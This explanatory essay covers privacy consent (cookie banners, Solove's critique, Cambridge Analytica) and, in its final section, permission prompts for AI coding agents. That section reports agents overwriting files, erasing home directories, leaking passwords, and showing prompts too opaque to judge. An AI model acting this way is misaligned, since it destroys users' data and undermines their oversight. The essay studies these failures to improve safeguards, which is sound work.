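A single browser setting removes most of the repeated consent requests. It also takes the question away from the website, which has an interest in the answer, so the site can no longer hide "Reject all" behind a second page. The risk of manipulative design moves to the browser, where a regulator has a handful of companies to supervise instead of hundreds of thousands of sites.

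Choosing once does much less for understanding. Someone who sets her browser to refuse doesn't need to know where her data would have gone, but someone who sets it to accept knows less than a person who reads a banner, because she decides before she has seen any of the sites. Signals that let people consent separately to each company and purpose would make consent specific again, but they would also bring back the long lists that almost nobody opens.

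Unless the law forbids it, a website can also respond to a refusal signal by demanding a subscription, which would leave the football parent on Facebook with the same choice as before. Companies that already ignore the "Reject all" button could ignore a signal too, but a uniform signal makes this easier for regulators to detect. An investigator can visit each site with the setting on and then off, and compare the trackers that load, without needing software that recognises every banner's buttons.

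## What the privacy cases have in common: the argument against privacy self-management

Even if every cookie banner had equal buttons for accepting and refusing, websites obeyed every refusal, and browsers carried people's answers from site to site, the reader in Lyon would still have to decide what to allow, knowing little about where her data might end up. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, doubts that anyone can make such decisions well. He explains why in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, which he posted as a draft in November 2012 and published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2013.

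Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for the approach in which the law gives people rights, such as the right to be told about data collection and asked to agree to it, and leaves them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. He considers it a necessary part of privacy law but objects that lawmakers rely on it for most privacy protection.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five steps:

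1. A company may do almost anything with personal data if it has told people and they have agreed.
2. This makes sense only if people can judge whether agreeing is good for them.
3. Most people cannot, because they are uninformed and their judgement is skewed.
4. Even a rational, fully informed person could not, because there are too many decisions and their consequences depend on things she cannot know.
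5. Consent therefore gives people little real control, and it should not be the main thing that makes data use acceptable.

The first step describes American law better than European law, which limits what a company may do even after people have agreed. But European law still leaves people to decide for themselves whether agreeing to advertising is wise, as long as their consent is valid.

Solove breaks the third step, the cognitive problems, into several obstacles. People don't read privacy policies. If they do, they don't understand them, and if they understand them, they usually lack the expertise to judge the consequences. Even people with that expertise may judge badly. He also cites a 2005 survey in which 75% of respondents wrongly believed that a site with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies.

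Skewed judgement is a separate problem because it affects even people who know the facts. The benefits of sharing data are immediate, while the harms are uncertain and come later. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) gives the example of a shopper offered a 10% discount if she lets an online shop track her. She knows what the discount is worth, but to weigh it against the tracking, she would have to guess what she will look at in the coming years and what an algorithm will infer from it. Solove also cites research finding that people share more when they feel in control, whether or not they are. A "Manage options" button can therefore make people less careful even if they never press it.

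The structural problems in the fourth step would remain even if people had none of these failings. The first is scale, which Solove compares to five or six teachers each assigning a student a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. Each website's request may be modest, but nobody is responsible for the total.

The second structural problem is aggregation. A company can combine harmless facts that a person has revealed over the years to learn something she would never have told anyone. Solove imagines someone who has disclosed 50,000 pieces of data without harm. She then discloses one more harmless-looking piece, and a new algorithm combines it with older data to reveal a damaging fact. To check in advance whether the new piece was safe, she would have had to compare it with everything she had revealed before. Checking pairs alone would take 50,000 comparisons, and harmful combinations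 may involve dozens of facts. Most combinations reveal nothing, but she can't tell which ones will.

The third problem is that people must weigh the harm when a company collects their data, but the harm depends on what happens to the data later. Solove compares most privacy violations to bee stings, because one is a nuisance but a thousand can kill. A person who judges each request separately may reasonably accept every one and still end up worse off than if she had refused them all.

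Judging requests one at a time also leaves out the effects on other people. Solove argues that privacy supports free thought and democratic life, so one person's decision affects everyone. He adds that some uses of data, such as medical research, benefit people who were never asked. A system based only on individual consent will allow some data uses that harm society and block some that help it.

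### Which problems would survive perfect notices

Most proposed reforms try to improve the notice. At best, they would produce a short, accurate statement of what the company will do, which everybody reads and understands.

| Problem | Evidence from the privacy cases | With perfect notices |
|---|---|---|
| People are uninformed | Most students skipped NameDrop's privacy policy, and few Android users understood permissions | Solved for the company's own plans |
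| Judgement is skewed | The layout of a cookie banner changes the answer | Remains |
| There are too many companies | Reading every policy would take hundreds of hours a year | Smaller, but remains |
| Harm comes from combining data | Banners list hundreds of companies that receive data | Remains |
| Costs are unknown in advance | A website's operator doesn't know who will end up with the data | Remains |

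Scale is the easiest problem to reduce. If reading a perfect notice and deciding took one minute, the 1,462 sites that McDonald and Cranor assumed would take about 24 hours a year instead of 244. For people who want to refuse, a browser signal could remove most of the remaining time. Solove concedes that a blanket refusal is easy to automate, but doubts that software could weigh risks and benefits for someone who wants to accept some uses of data and refuse others.

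The evidence for aggregation is the weakest. Studies of cookie banners show that data reach many companies, but none of these studies examined what the companies learned by combining the data, so support for this premise has to come from elsewhere.

Two findings from the privacy cases do not fit Solove's 2013 argument. First, Meta's users may have understood the choice between tracking and a fee and still had no acceptable way to refuse. Solove's 2024 article adds this lack of real choice to his list of problems. Second, some websites ignore "Reject all" even when the visitor understood the question and meant to refuse. This is a failure of enforcement, which stricter policing could in principle fix without changing the law's reliance on consent.

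### The transparency paradox

Perfect notices are also impossible to write. A notice that fully describes a company's practices is too long and technical for people to read, and one short enough to read leaves out the details that would change their minds. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, called this the transparency paradox.

If the newspaper in Lyon told its readers, "We share your data with partners to show you relevant advertisements," they would understand every word but not learn how many partners there are, how long the partners keep the data, or what else the partners know about each reader. If the newspaper listed all this for 315 companies, hardly anyone would read it. A summary with links to the details does not resolve the paradox, because the newspaper has to choose what goes in the summary, and few readers follow the links.

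Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, sees a deeper flaw in assuming that people can understand all the relevant facts when they make a deal with a company. Some of those facts do not exist yet, because advertising companies change partners and find new uses for old data. A full description would soon be out of date. In a later paper with Solon Barocas, she wrote that the necessary detail "would overwhelm even savvy users".

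Solove writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he cannot say with confidence whether he should use a smart doorbell or share details of his life on Facebook. To decide properly, he would have to question a company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine its security, then do the same for every other company that holds his data.

Notices have a legal defence that doesn't depend on anyone reading them. Sloan and Warner (2014), in *Beyond Notice and Choice*, explain that American courts apply a "duty to read". If someone had a fair opportunity to read a contract and chose not to, the court treats her as knowing what it contains. The duty rests on the sensible principle that a person who could easily have found out about a risk, and decided not to, can't complain when it materialises.

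Sloan and Warner accept, for the sake of argument, that people have a duty to read privacy notices, and find that notices fail anyway because none could contain enough information. Companies keep data for a long time and analyse them in ways nobody can specify beforehand. A duty to read can make a person responsible only for what she would have learned by reading.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

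In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it and allowed it to read their profiles. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about an installer's friends, including their birthdays, locations and the pages they had "liked". Friends could prevent this only by finding a setting that controlled what apps used by other people could collect about them. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for American election campaigns. In 2018 Facebook estimated that the data of up to 87 million people might have been shared improperly.

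The app may therefore have reached more than 300 other people for every person who installed the quiz. Even if every installer had carefully read a perfect notice and agreed to it, only about 0.3% of the people affected would have consented. Facebook could argue that the others, who had never seen the app, had accepted its terms and left the setting alone, but the European Court of Justice rejected that kind of consent by silence in its ruling on pre-ticked boxes.

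The installers' consent was doubtful too. According to the FTC's complaint against Cambridge Analytica, about half of the people first asked for their profile data refused. The app then showed users a promise not to download their names or other identifying information, which the FTC alleged was false. Honest notices would have fixed this problem but would not have protected the installers' friends.

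The case also illustrates scale, one of the structural problems Solove describes. A Facebook user who wanted to protect herself would have had to keep track of the apps that several hundred friends installed, even if she had installed none herself.

Aggregation made the data valuable because it could reveal traits people had not stated. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the likes of about 58,000 volunteers, for things such as bands and brands of crisps, to predict traits such as political affiliation. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Picking between two people is easier than classifying a stranger, so the figure overstates how well a campaign could label any one voter, but it still shows that people disclose more than each click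 suggests.

Nobody could have predicted the harm either. A person who took a quiz in 2014 had no reason to expect a political consultancy to get the data. Cambridge Analytica's profiles probably didn't change many votes, so the eventual harm may have been smaller than the scandal implied. But the quiz takers' friends never got to decide whether to take the risk.

Kogan was partly to blame, because Facebook's policies forbade him from passing the data on. But Facebook itself had let developers collect data from users' friends. In April 2014 it announced that it would close most of this access, and gave existing apps a year to adapt. The change protected friends without requiring them to make any decision. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about their control over their data, including what apps could learn about them through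 their friends.

### Learning about people who refused

Kogan's app took the friends' data directly. A company can also use what some people reveal to infer facts about others that it never collected. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the tyranny of the minority, because the few people willing to disclose something determine what companies can infer about everyone else.

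Their best-known example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to identify pregnant customers early. Some women had told Target they were pregnant by signing up for a gift registry. Target compared their shopping with other customers' and found purchases that tended to go with pregnancy, such as certain lotions and supplements. It could then score every customer whose purchases it recorded, so a woman who had deliberately kept her pregnancy off the registry could still receive a high score.

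Her refusal failed because she could control only her own disclosure, and Target could make the prediction without it. Target learned the pattern from a small group of volunteers and applied it to the ordinary shopping records that nearly everyone supplies. To protect herself, she would have had to hide her shopping too, before she knew that buying lotion could reveal what she had refused to disclose.

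The volunteers' influence is stronger in social networks because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Mislove and colleagues (2010) found in *You Are Who You Know* that they could infer some attributes of university students on Facebook with high accuracy when as few as 20% of the users had revealed theirs. The method only works for attributes that friends tend to share, such as a student's year of study.

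Suppose 80% of users refused to reveal an attribute that a company could infer. A regulator who looked only at the consent records would conclude that the system had respected most people's wishes, even though the company might know the attribute for nearly all users. The consent rate is therefore a poor measure of who keeps their privacy when data can be inferred.

Asking everyone affected is impractical. A company would need permission from every customer to apply a pattern it had not yet discovered, or permission from all of a user's friends before she could install a quiz app. Either would multiply the requests that already exhaust people.

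### When consent does work

The cases do not show that consent always fails. *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (Richards and Hartzog, 2019) argues that online consent is most likely to be valid when people are asked infrequently, when the possible harm is easy to imagine, and when they have incentives to choose consciously and seriously. The further a request falls from these conditions, the more suspect the consent.

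Consent to surgery can meet all three conditions. A patient rarely has an operation, can picture what might go wrong, and has a strong reason to ask questions. Cookie banners meet none of them, because they appear many times a day, the harm is remote, and the visitor wants to read an article.

Browser malware warnings are more like surgical consent than cookie consent, because they are rare and the threat of an infected computer is easy to grasp. Most users in Akhawe and Felt's study heeded the warnings, which fits the conditions, although the study was not designed to test them.

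Richards and Hartzog also name three defects in consent. It is unwitting when people don't know what they are agreeing to, coerced when they would lose too much by refusing, and incapacitated when they are unable to consent, as with young children. Meta's subscription offer asked people only once, which is less often than a banner does, but the football parent who would lose her group by refusing had good reason to call her agreement coerced. Making requests rarer and more vivid does not remove that coercion.

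Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. People tire of the requests if a company asks about every use, but they can't foresee what they are permitting if it asks once for everything. Solove (2024) gives the example of an American law that required people's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. Netflix lobbied Congress to let customers share their viewing on social media without being asked each time, and since 2013 one agreement can cover up to two years of viewing. A customer who would happily share her taste in comedies may forget the agreement by the time she watches a film about a medical condition.

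### Could better notices rescue the model?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that sceptics have given up on notice too early. In *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012), he proposes "visceral" notices, which people experience directly instead of reading. His examples include the graphic health warnings that American regulators wanted on cigarette packets. A phone camera's shutter sound works similarly, since people nearby know at once that somebody has taken a picture.

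Solove replies that cancer can be shown in a picture, while the consequences of sharing data are too abstract. The reply is fair but incomplete, because some privacy facts are concrete. Since 2020, iPhones have shown a coloured dot while an app uses the camera or microphone. The dot appears at the relevant moment and requires no reading. Apple's tracking prompt is also short, and far more people refuse it than refuse cookies.

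Calo's proposal suits practices that are happening now and a person can stop. It is less useful for aggregation, because there is no moment when a phone could light up to show that a broker has combined a location record with last year's shopping. For the same reason, it would not have helped Kogan's 87 million, who were not using the app.

Simplifying written notices has a poor record. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, 2016) reports an experiment in which simpler formats had essentially no effect on what people understood, what they were willing to disclose or what protection they expected. The failure of these formats doesn't rule out a better one, but Kirsten Martin, in a study that Solove (2024) cites, found that people who had just read a privacy notice still believed it protected their data more than it did. They seem to have filled gaps in the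 notice with what they thought a decent company would do.

### Do people simply not care?

The most common defence of the present system is that people get the privacy they want. They say in surveys that privacy is important, then give away their data for small rewards. Researchers call this gap between attitudes and behaviour the privacy paradox. Some conclude that behaviour is the better guide to what people want, so the law should not protect privacy that people won't protect themselves.

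Solove (2021) argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* that people's survey answers about privacy and their decisions to share data don't measure the same preference. A shopper who gives a shop her email address for a discount has made a decision about one piece of data, one shop and one risk, while her survey answer concerns privacy in general. She may still care deeply about her medical records, just as people who ride motorcycles may still value their safety.

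Waldman, another privacy scholar, adds that platforms take advantage of the trouble people have weighing future risks against present rewards, and design their services to encourage sharing. The banner experiments support his claim about design.

Others are resigned. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015), in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, surveyed about 1,500 Americans and classed 58% as resigned to losing control of their data. These respondents agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and also that they had come to accept having little of it. Agreeing with two survey statements is a loose test, and some of the 58% may not mind very much. But resignation, unlike indifference, explains why people who say they want control stop trying to get it.

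They may also be right to stop, since many websites track visitors who refuse. A person who suspects that refusing achieves little has a good reason not to bother, so her click on "Accept" reflects her doubts about the system rather than her view of tracking.

Defenders of the paradox still have some evidence. Most of the Americans in the experiment by Farronato and colleagues seem to have meant to accept cookies, and it would be wrong to attribute all of those choices to manipulation or despair. Many people probably don't mind advertising cookies much but would object to an employer or insurer seeing what the cookies recorded, so their consent to the cookies is poor evidence that they would consent to that use.

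A company could test whether its users are indifferent to privacy by making it as easy to refuse as to accept and showing them that refusing had an effect. If they still accepted, their behaviour would be much stronger evidence of indifference, but few companies have an incentive to run that test.

### The charge of paternalism

If people can't manage their privacy, someone else has to make at least some of the decisions, and Solove considers this the most serious difficulty with his argument. Some people want their location tracked because it gets them better directions, and others gladly exchange data for free services. A law that overrode consent whenever it was poorly informed would override nearly all of it. Solove calls this the consent dilemma because consent often means little, but replacing it directly denies people choices.

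The dilemma extends beyond data. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes American law as relying more and more on consent while lawyers increasingly doubt that consent can do what the law assumes. *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (Elvy, 2024), an invited response to Solove, looks for ways to make consent more meaningful.

Other areas of law restrict choice. Solove points out that American regulators keep unsafe drugs off the market and set minimum safety standards for cars. Patients can still choose among approved drugs, and buyers can choose a motorcycle over a car. People rarely experience these rules as a loss of freedom, partly because they could not test a drug or a set of brakes themselves.

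The comparison is imperfect because a regulator can count how many patients a drug harms, but nobody has a similar count of people harmed by the use of their data. People also disagree about whether a targeted advertisement is a harm, a convenience or neither. A general ban on tracking is therefore harder to justify than a ban on faulty brakes. These problems do not weaken the case against uses that are plainly harmful, such as selling an abuse victim's address to her former partner.

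The charge of paternalism also assumes that the person who consents bears the consequences. Solove quotes John Stuart Mill as a source of lawyers' respect for consent. Mill defended people's freedom in matters that affect only themselves or others who have freely agreed. The 270,000 people who installed Kogan's app made a choice that affected 87 million people, almost none of whom had agreed. Stopping an app from taking a friend's data is no more paternalistic than stopping a driver from endangering pedestrians. Lawmakers can justify privacy rules that protect third parties without showing that anyone misjudged their own interests.

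### Remedies

Solove's 2013 proposals were modest. He recommended that the law take a consistent approach to consent that accounts for research on how people make decisions, accept that people can manage their privacy only selectively, pay more attention to later uses of data, and add substantive rules. By 2024 he had turned against efforts to make consent more genuine, and proposed that the law treat most consent as "murky".

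Murky consent would give a company a weak and limited licence to use data. The licence would depend on four duties:

- The company must ask in a way that suits the risk. A posted notice may do for minor uses, while dangerous ones need an explicit yes and a warning that slows people down. Trickery is never allowed.
- It must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- It must put people's interests before its own, which is the duty of loyalty.
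- It must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to them or to society.

Unlike under current law, a clear "yes" would not be enough to make a use of data lawful. Solove gives the example of a company that adds a line to its privacy policy allowing it to train AI on customers' data. If customers would not reasonably expect that use, neither the new line nor a click on "I agree" would make it lawful. Kogan's app would have failed the same test, since few people expect a friend's quiz to collect their birthday.

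Solove wants companies to be uncertain about how far the licence extends, because he thinks uncertainty will make them careful. He even suggests that clear opt-in consent makes matters worse by giving companies the confidence to use data aggressively, while the doubtful status of opt-out data encourages caution. The evidence for this is thin. Nearly all the popular websites that Rothchild compared shared data with third parties, mostly under American opt-out rules, which suggests little caution. An opt-in rule also helps people who refuse, because websites track them much less than they track people who accept.

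Uncertainty about which expectations are reasonable also hurts small shops, which can't afford lawyers to argue the question as Meta can. And expectations adapt to practice. If every app collected its users' contacts, people would come to expect it, and the practice would pass the test just because it was common.

Nissenbaum would judge data use by the norms of the setting the data comes from. Patients expect a doctor to share their records with a specialist but would be shocked if she sold the records to an employer. Sloan and Warner give the example of a pharmacist, who may ask which drugs a customer takes but not whether her marriage is happy. Such norms are older than the web and harder for a website to change. They offer less guidance on services with no offline equivalent, such as social networks. Sloan and Warner accept that developing good norms where none exist is a large part of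 the task.

A duty of loyalty can work without the rest of murky consent. Doctors and lawyers already owe this duty to their patients and clients, because those people depend on someone with more knowledge and power. Solove and several other scholars, including Richards and Hartzog, would extend it to companies that hold personal data. It would forbid a company from hiding "Reject all" on a second page to get more people to accept, no matter how many of them clicked willingly.

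The main objection comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company paid by advertisers can't put its users first, as a doctor can with patients, without giving up much of its business. Its directors also answer to shareholders. If courts took loyalty seriously, they might have to forbid behavioural advertising, a decision legislators should probably make openly. If courts were lenient, the duty of loyalty would forbid only the worst conduct and make the rest look better than it is.

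Legislators have already banned some uses of personal data. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and from showing profile-based advertisements to users they know to be minors. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2025 forbids the sale of sensitive data. These bans apply even when a user consents, so companies have no reason to ask users to read and accept a notice.

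Of the remedies discussed here, only bans work equally well for people who read notices carefully, people who click through them and people who were never asked for consent. Bans are also the bluntest remedy, and one might stop a patient group from selling its members' data to fund research. Legislators must predict which uses deserve a ban, and they are little better at this than anyone else. Target's pregnancy scores show how hard it is to define "sensitive data", because the company based them on records of lotion and supplement purchases.

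| Remedy | What it asks of the person | Protects people who were never asked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better notices | Reading and judging each request | No | Can't describe later uses |
| Murky consent | A quick answer at most | Partly, through the rule on social harm | Companies can't be sure what is lawful |
| Duty of loyalty | Nothing | Only if courts extend it beyond customers | Conflicts with advertising income |
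| Bans on particular uses | Nothing | Yes | Blocks some welcome uses and misses new ones |

*The Privacy Fallacy* proposes basing privacy law on concepts from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, instead of on individual choices. People would not have to predict a harm to be protected against it. But someone who was harmed would usually have to trace the harm to a company, which is difficult when hundreds of companies held the same data.

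In *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, Corren (2023) offers a way to limit the remaining consent requests. Regulators routinely estimate what a new rule will cost companies, and she wants them to count the burden that consent requests place on individuals as well. An estimate for the European cookie rule would then have included the hours people spend on banners. Such estimates would also give regulators a reason to drop requests about trivial uses, which could leave few enough for people to think about each one.

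Whichever remedy a legislature chooses, regulators have to be able to tell when a company violates it. A rule that apps may not read friends' data is easy to check, since an investigator can install an app and see what Facebook sends it. Judging whether a company was loyal to its users, or whether they would reasonably have expected a use of their data, means examining the company's plans and arguing over them case by case. Even the *Vanity Fair* case, which concerned cookies that anyone could observe in a browser, took years.

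## Permission prompts for AI coding agents

AI coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, are programs built on large language models that write code, edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. They prompt the developer for permission. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used such agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

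An agent that can use a developer's files can also delete them or leak a password, so most makers have their agents ask permission before certain actions. The developer then decides on each action separately, much as a web user decides on each data request.

### How an agent asks

A developer opens the agent in her project folder and types a task, such as fixing a login page that rejects valid passwords. The model proposes an action, perhaps running the project's tests. The program around the model checks the proposal against its rules and carries it out, blocks it, or shows the developer a permission prompt with the command. She can usually approve the command once, approve it and similar commands in future, or refuse. The result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action.

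According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a session can include hundreds of these rounds. The paper compares the rules that six agents apply when they use their own file-handling functions.

| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex | Goes ahead | Asks before reading, blocks changes |
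| OpenCode | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Blocks |
| Cursor | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Blocks |

Separate rules decide which commands need a prompt. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found these prompts in 15 of 21 agent products. They write that a single task, such as reorganising login code, can trigger dozens.

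A permission prompt is a consent request like the ones on websites and phones, such as Android's run-time requests. It appears while the user is trying to do something else, and her click counts as permission for an action whose effects she may not foresee.

A coding agent's permission prompt should be easier to answer well than a website's consent request, for two reasons. A website that sells advertising earns more if the visitor says yes, while the maker of a coding agent gains nothing when a developer approves a command that wipes her files. A deleted folder is also easier to picture than a profile held by a data broker. By Richards and Hartzog's conditions, that vividness counts in favour of the developer's consent, but dozens of prompts in one task count against it.

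### What Anthropic reported

The most detailed figures on how people answer permission prompts come from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, the outlines of an approach that Claude Code can present for approval.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw:

- In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allowed every command and another 43% had rules that come to nearly the same thing.
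- 62% had used a mode that skips prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" on a command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

The 62% figure includes both people who once turned off prompts for a single harmless command and people who turned off every prompt. The 25% figure is a better guide to how often people work without prompts, although it counts sessions, so heavy users have more weight.

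Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

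### How much the figures prove

Most commands that an agent proposes are safe, so even a perfectly attentive developer would approve most prompts. Let *q* be the share of prompts that deserve a refusal, *d* the chance that the developer refuses one of these, and *f* the chance that she refuses a harmless one. Then

refusal rate = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

Anthropic's users refused 3% of prompts. The table shows two invented developers who both do so.

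| | Dangerous prompts (*q*) | Refuses a dangerous one (*d*) | Refuses a harmless one (*f*) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| Inattentive developer | 1% | 13.6% | 2.9% | 3% |

A company that only counted clicks could not distinguish the first developer, who catches every danger, from the second, who misses most of them. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of inattention.

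The comparison with plans adds a little, because it shows that the same people do reject Claude Code's proposals when they read them and have an opinion about them. But a developer may reject a plan because she prefers another design, not because it is unsafe, and far more plans than commands probably deserve rejection.

The experiment is better evidence because everyone in it saw a command that deserved a refusal, but its setting limits what it shows. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. Paid participants also have a reason to hurry, though people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than they would alone. The refusal rate among developers protecting their own projects is probably higher than 13.6%, but nobody has measured it. Anthropic doesn't print the commands,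 so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, and it fits what researchers found when they repeated dialogs in the laboratory. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, and the post does not say whether the dangerous prompt's position was randomized. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some may have brought the habit from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command.

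There is independent evidence of a similar drift in code review, where developers check an agent's finished code before it joins a project. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), individual reviewers' approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or they may have learned that the agents' work was usually sound, and approval rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

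Anthropic had an interest in the result, because its post also announced that new sessions on most of its subscription plans would stop asking for approval of each action, and evidence that people approve carelessly supports that decision. This is a reason for others to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't make the 13.6% implausible, since the figure also reflects badly on a safeguard that Anthropic had relied on until then. Usually, a second AI model replaces the person and decides on each request. Anthropic reports that its version blocked 89% of the experiment's dangerous commands, but Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, object that users get little insight into such reviewers or control over them.

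### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

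Like NameDrop's older participants, they probably overstated how carefully they read. The respondents were also volunteers, who may hold stronger views about permissions than most developers. But the survey shows how people ration their attention. About three-quarters (76.6%) look harder at a request to write, delete or gain administrator rights, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly everybody (98.1%) is comfortable letting an agent read files without changing them. Many have firm limits too:

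| Request | Respondents who would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

Skimming routine requests to save attention for risky ones is sensible if the developer can tell them apart, but it fails when a risky request looks routine.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents more directly about their behaviour in a survey in August and September 2026. The sample excludes 380 submissions that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise doubtful. Of the users, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

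Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve some kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Careless approval matters even when developers review the code, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in it.

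Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and grow more tired of prompts, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused it. Most respondents also said they were very concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, so this looks like another case of the privacy paradox. A developer may worry about agents in general but not about a command she is asked to approve.

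Developers who gave their agents more independence also approved actions without close review more often, but they did not use more safeguards. Permission prompts may therefore get the least attention from the developers who delegate the most.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Surveys and experiments don't show what happens when a harmful action goes ahead. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of 13 coding agents misusing files, mainly from bug trackers and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports, 49 showed that an attack would work, and the other 83 described a flaw without demonstrating an effect.

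Agents overwrote source files, erased home directories and leaked passwords. In 42% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Among losses where the reports made clear whether the owner could recover, 40% were at least partly permanent.

The user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. Six reports involved both causes.

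Zhong and colleagues give an example of an uninformative prompt, which appeared when they asked Codex to replace one word in a file. It showed a long single-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the new text. A user would have to work out from the script which file would change. The user would probably approve, having just asked for the change. The prompt also offered an option to stop asking about the editing command in the script.

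Public reports over-represent disasters, because people rarely report that an agent did no damage. The collection therefore can't show how often agents cause damage, or whether people with prompts switched on fare better. It is also unclear how many of the 80 users would have refused the harmful action if they had seen a prompt. Anthropic's experiment suggests that many would not have. The reports do show that both problems have caused people to lose files, and that the second would remain even if everyone read every prompt.

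### Prompts that show consequences

Many prompts don't tell people what they need to know, so a better prompt might help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using office tasks instead of coding. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the full invoices, and an ordinary prompt doesn't tell the user that.

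They divided 80 volunteers among four designs of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, of which six were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
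| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, that sentence stated that the file came from the raw invoices and that sending it would transfer those invoices to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The added sentence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the sentence cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point rise.

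Even with the best of these prompts, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the plain prompt. At 50 prompts a day, a developer would spend 28 minutes answering them instead of 14. Participants had good reason to stay alert because half the requests were unsafe, and their only task was to review requests. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habituation becomes the main danger when unsafe requests are rare. Their results show how well people can do with better information while they are paying attention, so they are a useful upper limit for everyday work.

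The transparency paradox affects these prompts too, but less than it affects privacy notices, because the facts about a single file transfer already exist when the agent asks for permission.

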